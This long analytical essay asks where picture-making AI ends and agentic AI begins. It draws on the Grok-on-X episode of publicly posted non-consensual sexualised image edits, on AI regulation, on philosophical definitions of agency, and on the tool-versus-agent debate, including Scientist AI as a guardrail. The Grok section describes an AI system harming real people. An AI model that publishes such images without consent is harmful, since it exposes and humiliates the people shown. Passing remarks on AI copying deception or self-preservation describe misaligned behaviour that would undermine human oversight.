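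CCDH's estimate for children is based on 101 images in its sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is more than 1,700 images a day. Vergnolle's opinion article *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is CCDH's central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's category is probably broader than the legal one.

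None of these totals is a count of victims. According to *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, an automated news summary from Particle News, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Its total of 3 million images may therefore include pictures of invented people and of users who asked for edits of themselves.

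### Which model drew the pictures

xAI's published material doesn't describe how the account worked in January 2026, but the available evidence suggests that a language model called a separate image model. The image model from 2024 had its own name, Aurora. Mintlify's *Grok 4.1*, an unofficial copy of a chat model's instructions, directs requests for new and edited pictures to Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists text as the only output of a model from April 2026, and xAI's developer documentation shows a later model, Grok 4.7, with an image-generation tool.

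If the account worked the same way, a language model read the public request and called the image model, which edited the photograph, and ordinary software then posted the result under Grok's name. In that case, the complete system both made and published the picture, but no single network did both.

### The step that affected other people

Grok's account posted each edited photograph as a public reply, which immediately exposed the person shown to an audience. An unpublished picture may still wrong the person it shows, but only the requester can see it unless someone shares it later.

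The January restrictions help to separate generation from posting, because they changed where images could appear more than what Grok could generate. X blocked the account from publishing many of these edits, but Grok's app and website could still make sexual images in private. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that similar tools existed elsewhere, but that the spread on X was unique in its scale and in being public.

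Automatic posting was therefore the decisive step, because nobody had to look at a picture before it was published. A person using an ordinary editing app sees the picture first and can still delete it. On X, the request was the last human decision, so responsibility lies with the users who made the requests and with the company that connected an image generator to a public account. An assistant with access to someone's email account could likewise send something that nobody had reviewed.

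Distribution then increased the harm, because X's feeds and other users could spread a reply to more people. The counts cover images posted, not how many people saw them, so they don't measure how much harm distribution added.

### An image that people spread

A false, apparently AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread differently in May 2023. Verified accounts on Twitter, as X was then called, shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.3%, then recovered within minutes as officials denied there had been an explosion.

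In that case, people decided to post the picture, and whatever program made it had no connection to their accounts. Share prices fell because traders, or their software, treated the picture as real. Grok's edits appeared under the chatbot's name, often below the request, and could do harm without deceiving anyone. A denial helped share prices recover, but it can't undo a person's exposure. On 5 January, one woman demanded the immediate deletion of an image of herself and wrote that she had never given permission.

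The philosopher J. L. Austin provided terms for this difference in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He distinguished saying something from bringing something about by saying it. A host who tells a guest "that handle is cracked" has said something about a cup. If the guest then puts the cup down, the host has brought that about by speaking. Austin also identified a third act, which the host performs in saying the words. The host warns the guest, even if the guest ignores the warning.

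The people who posted the Pentagon image caused share prices to fall, but only because others reacted. Publishing a sexualised edit is more like giving the warning, since the picture is public as soon as the post appears. The distress that follows is a further effect. Austin was writing about human speakers, and an automated account may not intend to warn, insult or humiliate anyone. But words can have effects the speaker didn't intend, so this part of his distinction can apply to software whether or not it has intentions.

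### When outputs change later inputs

A model's output can also change the cases that the model will meet later. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this in a 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*. If θ stands for a model's weights and D(θ) for the cases that arise once the model is in use, they measure its error as

risk(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary training treats the cases as fixed. Here, changing θ changes the cases as well as the predictions.

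Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it expects to default, which makes default more likely. If the default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts, a prediction of 10% leads to a default rate of 15%. When the bank retrains its model and predicts 15%, the default rate rises to 17.5%. After more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 20%. The forecast is now accurate, but it causes half of the defaults.

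The idea applies only partly to Grok, because an edited photograph isn't a forecast, but D still depends on θ. Each public reply showed other users what the account would do, which may have prompted more requests of the same kind. The fourteenfold rise in images fits such a loop, but Musk's posts and the news coverage could also explain it.

### Content and conduct in law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, groups making content with acting. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". A picture counts as content, and a social network can count as a virtual environment. This definition determines which systems the Act covers, and other articles set out what their makers and users may do.

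Other rules apply to particular steps between a request and an audience.

| Rule | What it regulates | Does it cover a picture in a private chat? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | knowingly publishing intimate images without consent; platforms' removal of them within 48 hours of a valid request | no |
| UK Online Safety Act | illegal content that users can share with one another, among other things | mostly no |
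| UK criminal law since 6 February 2026 | creating or requesting intimate images without consent, as well as sharing them | yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | how large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services | not directly |
| EU AI Act since 2 December 2026 | supplying or using AI systems that generate such images without consent | yes |

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and its requirement that platforms remove images took effect in May 2026. It covers AI-generated images, but its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many edits that put adults in revealing clothing are not covered. The criminal offence also requires that a person publish the image knowingly, which is easier to apply to someone who uploads a picture than to an account that posts one automatically.

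In the UK, Ofcom (2026), which enforces the Online Safety Act, could investigate X over the spread of the images, but not the separate Grok service for creating illegal ones. It opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. In February, it explained that the Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with other users of the service, or if they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation on 3 February into how X and xAI had used personal data in developing and deploying Grok.

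In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. By October, it had gathered extensive evidence and was deciding whether X had complied with its duties, but it had not issued a provisional decision. It also reported that SpaceXAI had blocked people in the UK from generating or viewing pornographic images on the separate service.

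The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it submitted a risk report before doing so. It is also examining X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. Vergnolle, writing in December while the investigation continued, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

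A 2026 change in EU law shifted the focus from the image to the system that makes it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that, since 2 December, nobody may sell, operate or use AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Digi24's *Interdicție la nivelul UE pentru imaginile sexuale generate fără consimțământ cu AI* quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, who argued that removing content after the harm is done is not enough.

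The ban also covers services without sufficient safeguards, as Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) explains, so it can apply to a general image generator as well as an app built for this purpose. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the European Parliament members behind the ban, said the aim was to ban the technology itself. A Luxembourg data protection official cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) said that the rules instead concern a system's intended purpose and use. The official's description fits the rules better, because a generator that can edit photographs of people remains legal if its provider adequately prevents this misuse.

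Enforcement is still weak. Nine of the ten most popular websites for making such images in the EU were accessible on the day the ban began, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint regulators, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. EDRi, a European digital rights network, criticises lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the ban through the wrong procedure, and points out that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home.

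## What the cases share, and whether a boundary remains

The table below shows how the ten cases fare on the four candidate tests. In the last column, "no" means that training rewarded the model for matching recordings, regardless of what its outputs caused.

| Case | What the networks output | Where the output goes | Do results return before the next output? | Did training select for effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
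| Gato | text, button presses, motor commands | games, simulators, a robot arm | yes | no |
| RT-2 | text, motor commands | a robot arm, if software passes them on | yes | no |
| UniPi | video, then motor commands | a robot arm | no | no |
| CoT-VLA | a picture, then motor commands | a robot arm | yes, after each chunk | no |
| π0.7 | text, pictures and motor commands, from three networks | a robot | yes | partly, through labels for speed and quality |
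| Gemini Robotics 2 | text from one model, motor commands from another | a robot | yes | unclear |
| Cosmos 3 | text, pictures, video, sound, motor commands | a screen or a robot | only as a policy | no, for the base generator |
| FLUX 3 Action | video and motor commands | a robot arm | yes | no |
| Chat assistants | text and pictures, often from separate networks | a screen or the user's accounts | yes, when they use tools | yes, if people's approval counts |
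| Grok on X | text and pictures | public replies | only through users' new requests | unclear |

Each test sorts the cases differently. In its experiments, UniPi moved a robot without a closed loop. A chat assistant that corrects a web page from screenshots passes the closed-loop test, even though everything it changes is on a private computer.

The last column is unexpected, because most of the robot controllers learned by matching recordings, while the chat assistants have the best claim to a "yes". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, say that general-purpose AI is trained mainly to predict how a text continues and to give answers that human raters will like. If a rater's approval counts as an effect, an assistant that writes and draws passes a test that RT-2 fails. Gato's "no" also needs qualifying, because most of the specialists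 it copied had learned their behaviour from reward.

Grok's account did the most evident harm to people, although its harmful outputs were pictures and nothing suggests that training had selected them for their effects. Cosmos 3 has split entries because the same base weights can serve as an image generator in one run and a policy in the next. The tests therefore often classify a use of a network rather than the network itself.

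### Definitions of agency

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more careful definitions. Three systems are useful for testing them: an image generator, a robot policy that learned by imitation, and one that learned from reward. A policy that perfectly imitates the cup recordings still grasps the cup by the rim, which is riskier, in 40% of attempts, while one that learned from a reward for upright cups would grasp the handle every time.

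The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer has good reason to do this wherever it works better than calculating from physics. For the image generator, "it wants to draw what the prompt describes" correctly predicts a cup on a shelf, which nobody could work out by hand from billions of weights. For the imitator, "it wants the cup safely on the shelf" predicts where the arm will go but not the rim grasps, and "it copies the people in the recordings" predicts its behaviour better. For the reward-trained policy, the goal of getting the cup safely onto the shelf predicts both where the arm will go and how it will grasp the cup.

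Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal that its outputs serve. Both kinds of explanation start with equal weight, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability that the goal-based explanations, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and M_device is the same for the rule-based ones. The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal-based explanations came out about 940 times as probable. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the rules won easily. One roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have done, and the triangle still counted as an agent.

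A system needn't plan ahead to count as an agent in this sense. Orseau and colleagues point to the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go program, which can play well without searching through future moves. Saying that the network wants to win explains its play far better than listing its weights does. An image generator may also be better explained by a goal than by its weights.

The cup task exposes a limit of the method. Suppose a policy faces the same view 100 times and takes the handle 60 times. With the paper's simpler formulas, the goal "keep the cup upright" and a rule with unknown odds both give this record a probability of

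1 / (101 · C(100, 60))

where C(100, 60) is the number of ways to choose which 60 attempts used the handle. The probability of agency therefore stays at 50%. It would also stay at 50% for a policy that took the handle all 100 times, so this record can't distinguish the imitator from the reward-trained policy. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make this objection in general terms: when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can't shorten the description. They add that the method looks only at what a system does, so it may count a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly as an agent.

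"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing water flow through a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

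Suppose someone greases the cup's handle, so that nine in ten grasps of it topple the cup. With their weights frozen, both robot policies would still reach for the handle as often as before. A frozen image generator likewise draws the same picture whether it goes to a private chat or a public page. Kenton and colleagues accept that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, but they count the training process that produced it as one, because training in the changed world would produce a different policy.

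The three systems respond differently to retraining. The reward-trained policy switches to the rim. The imitator changes only if people notice the grease and record new demonstrations, so it counts as an agent only if those people are included in the system. An image generator that learns from captioned photographs never changes in response to what its pictures cause.

Training on people's ratings is a less clear case, but another of the paper's examples helps. A recommendation system learns to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If engineers fitted that model to real clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would alter the model and, through it, the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system may influence people in a goal-directed way, although training on predicted clicks might seem to remove any incentive to change users' opinions.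 An image generator that learns from a model of human ratings has the same structure.

The definition relies on dividing a causal model into ordinary variables and "mechanisms", which determine how the ordinary variables behave. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that nothing settles which variables are mechanisms, so two diagrams of essentially the same situation can give opposite answers. Another problem is that freezing the weights doesn't rule out all adaptation. A chat assistant that clicks "Publish" and sees a draft open instead can choose another button next time, and someone could reasonably call that a change of policy.

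In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no definition of agency can avoid such choices. They list four conditions for agency: a boundary around the system, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting its behaviour to that goal. Judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior decision, and together these decisions form a reference frame. An analyst can draw the boundary of π0.7 around its picture-making network alone or around all three networks and the robot. The analyst must also decide which goals count, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal of doing so. A frozen policy moves its gripper differently when the cup is in a different place, which is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if the underlying rule has to change.

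Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof, and the choice between frames, to later work. Agency can depend on a reference frame, as speed does, without being a matter of taste. The next table applies each definition to the three systems.

| Definition | Image generator | Imitation-trained policy | Reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does assuming a goal help prediction? | yes, for what the picture shows | yes, for where the arm goes | yes, for the grasp too |
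| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal or a rule explain the behaviour better? | possibly a goal | depends on how well the demonstrators did | a goal, given varied enough behaviour |
| Kenton and colleagues, frozen network: would it adapt to new effects? | no | generally no | generally no |
| Kenton and colleagues, with its training | only if it learns from people's reactions | only if people record new demonstrations | yes |
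| Abel and colleagues | depends on the frame | depends on the frame | depends on the frame |

### How a prediction becomes a plan

A network that only predicts can also produce plans, by a method that resembles prompting an image generator. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the mathematics. For every step of a task, he adds a yes-or-no variable that stands for "this step went well", and makes its probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step (zero at best, otherwise negative). Assuming that every step went well then gives

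p(trajectory | success) ∝ p(trajectory) · exp(total reward)

where a trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, and ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor favours trajectories that are likely to happen, and the second favours those with good results.

Suppose engineers record a robot arm making random pairs of movements with a cup beside a shelf. Each movement is either a lift or a slide towards the shelf. A trajectory succeeds and has a weight of one if the cup ends up on the shelf. Otherwise, its weight is zero.

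| Movements | Share of recordings | Cup ends up on the shelf | Share of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| lift, then slide | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| slide, then lift | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| lift twice | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| slide twice | 25% | 0% | 0% |

A model that imitates these recordings perfectly gets the cup onto the shelf 25% of the time. If the same model samples only from futures in which the cup is on the shelf, 80% of its samples are "lift, then slide". A robot that carries out the sampled movements succeeds in 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68% of attempts. Nobody demonstrated the task on purpose or trained the model on a reward. Squaring the success rates before weighting the trajectories, much as guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt, raises the share of "lift, then slide" to 94% and the robot's success rate to 76%.

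The sampled futures are too optimistic, because they all end with the cup on the shelf, while the real robot fails about a third of the time. Levine warns that this optimism also leads to risky choices. For example, carrying the cup slowly might have a reward of −3, while throwing it has a reward of 0 if it lands on the shelf (10% of throws) and −10 if it breaks. Throwing is much worse on average, at −9. But the weights are exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 for carrying and 0.1 · exp(0) + 0.9 · exp(−10) ≈ 0.10 for throwing, so a model that began with no preference would throw the cup two times in three. In his remedy, conditioning on success changes the choice of action but not the odds of each outcome. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also criticises this framing and presents a modified version.

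Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built a planner on the same principle. Their system is Diffuser, which UniPi later used as a baseline. It removes noise from a whole trajectory at once and samples in proportion to

p(trajectory) · h(trajectory)

where h encodes what the user wants. Two techniques from image generation supply h. One is guidance, with a reward estimate steering the noise removal where an image generator would use a label such as "cat". The other is inpainting, in which a generator fills in the missing part of a photograph. Diffuser fixes the first situation and the goal, then fills in everything between them. It can't generate the steps in order of time, because the first movement depends on where the last one has to end.

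A sampled plan may never be carried out, so sampling one isn't enough to pursue it. Diffuser carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the result and samples a new plan. If a person pushes the cup back, the next plan starts from the cup's new position and still ends with it on the shelf. Reaching the same result from many starting points, despite interference, is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

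The goal belongs to the whole system, though, not the network. If h were set to "cup on the floor", the same weights would plan for that. Similarly, π0.7 receives the request for a good outcome at run time, through its quality labels. The network's predictions are also frozen, so if someone greases the handle, the system may keep planning the old grasp until engineers retrain it.

### Tools, agents and Scientist AI

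People were debating whether a planner that only displays its plans is safer than one that carries them out before any of these models existed. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research organisation that worried about dangerous AI agents for neglecting "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one without driving the car.

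*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints his argument, describes tools and agents as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can build a tool and leave out execution. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute's director called the objection mistaken but admitted that the institute had not answered it clearly.

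Other readers replied that anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by adding the missing step. *Tools want to become agents* also argues that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, because the tool is one of its owner's most capable resources.

The essayist Gwern gave the fullest reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic part of the argument is that if a human check takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed, so competitors will remove the check. Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and how long to think about each problem. Finally, Gwern argues that tools affect the world too. So many drivers follow the routes that map software displays that traffic patterns change.

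Events support the economic argument better than the argument about learning. OpenAI's Dots can ask for approval or act without it, so Karnofsky's second step is now a setting, and OpenAI has extended Dots from expensive plans to cheap ones. But robot controllers such as FLUX 3 Action get much of their ability from passively predicting video. Gwern's point about map software is the most relevant to image generators because it applies to any picture that people act on.

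Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of a non-agentic system in 2025 with a proposal called Scientist AI. It would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions with probabilities. Engineers would train it to explain what people do and say rather than to copy them or earn high ratings from them. Scientists could use it for research. It could also serve as a guardrail for an agent, estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

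Scientist AI could avoid forecasts that change what they predict, like the bank's, by answering as if it did not exist or had no influence on the world. Its training objective would not depend on the effects of its answers, so training couldn't favour answers for those effects.

Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn their proposed system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and feeding back the results of each action. The shelf example shows how little this takes, since it used only conditional probabilities. A guardrail's estimates also affect the world by design, because they determine which actions go ahead. The proposal could therefore remove one danger, that a system acquires its own goals in training, but it relies on separate safeguards, security and law to control what people connect the system to. Gwern's economic argument applies here too, because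 a company may prefer an agent that acts without waiting.

### Four positions on the boundary

One position is that the type of output never marked a boundary between picture-makers and agents. In RT-2, the same token could be part of an answer or a movement, and Cosmos 3 processes image and action tokens with the same layers. The best objection is that an image file can't send an email or run code unless someone builds software to convert it, which can be hard, as attempts to turn generated video into robot commands showed. Output type therefore limits what a system can do today, but it is a poor basis for a distinction in principle, because an engineer can remove the limit without changing what the network is for.

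The closed loop is a stronger candidate for the boundary, and both Diffuser and Bengio and colleagues' concession depend on it. But a thermostat also has a closed loop, and Grok's account harmed people without needing one. The boundary also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the system. A person who looks at a picture, asks for a change and looks again closes a loop around an ordinary image generator. The test is still useful as a test of control. An engineer can use it to judge whether a system can keep working towards a result when something goes wrong, but not whether a single output is harmless.

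Selection for consequences divides the systems differently, because both pictures and movements can come from either kind of training.

| | Learned by matching recordings | Learned from a score for results |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and video | UniPi's video generator | EVA's video generator, rewarded for motion a robot could carry out; image generators trained on people's ratings |
| Movements | RT-2, CoT-VLA | RECAP, in part; most of the specialists that Gato copied |

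Kenton and colleagues' definition supports this position, which also gives a reason for caution, because further training will push a reward-trained system towards whatever scores well, including the flawed videos that earned EVA's generator high rewards. The strongest objection is that a system can also acquire goals through imitation. Demonstrators choose movements that work, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that copies people may also copy deception or self-preservation. Selection can also happen after training, as when software samples several possible futures and carries out the best one, so an investigator would have to examine how engineers run a system as well as how they trained it.

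The remaining view is that agency is a matter of degree or depends on the observer's description. Bengio and colleagues say the degree depends on a system's intelligence, how goal-directed it is and how much it can do. By that measure, connecting an image generator to an email account makes the whole system more agentic, even though the model's weights stay the same. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues gives a number, but it expresses an observer's confidence that a system is an agent, not the system's degree of agency.

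The main objection to this view is that it can justify any answer. If a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill, calling a robot an agent is uninformative. Abel and colleagues suggest usefulness as one way to choose between descriptions. By that standard, the closed loop and selection for consequences are better criteria here, because each yields predictions that an engineer can check. After deciding what belongs to the system and whether retraining counts, the engineer can grease the handle and see whether the robot's grasp changes. The engineer can test an image generator in the same way, by changing what its pictures cause and seeing whether it produces different ones. Neither criterion separates all pictures from all actions.
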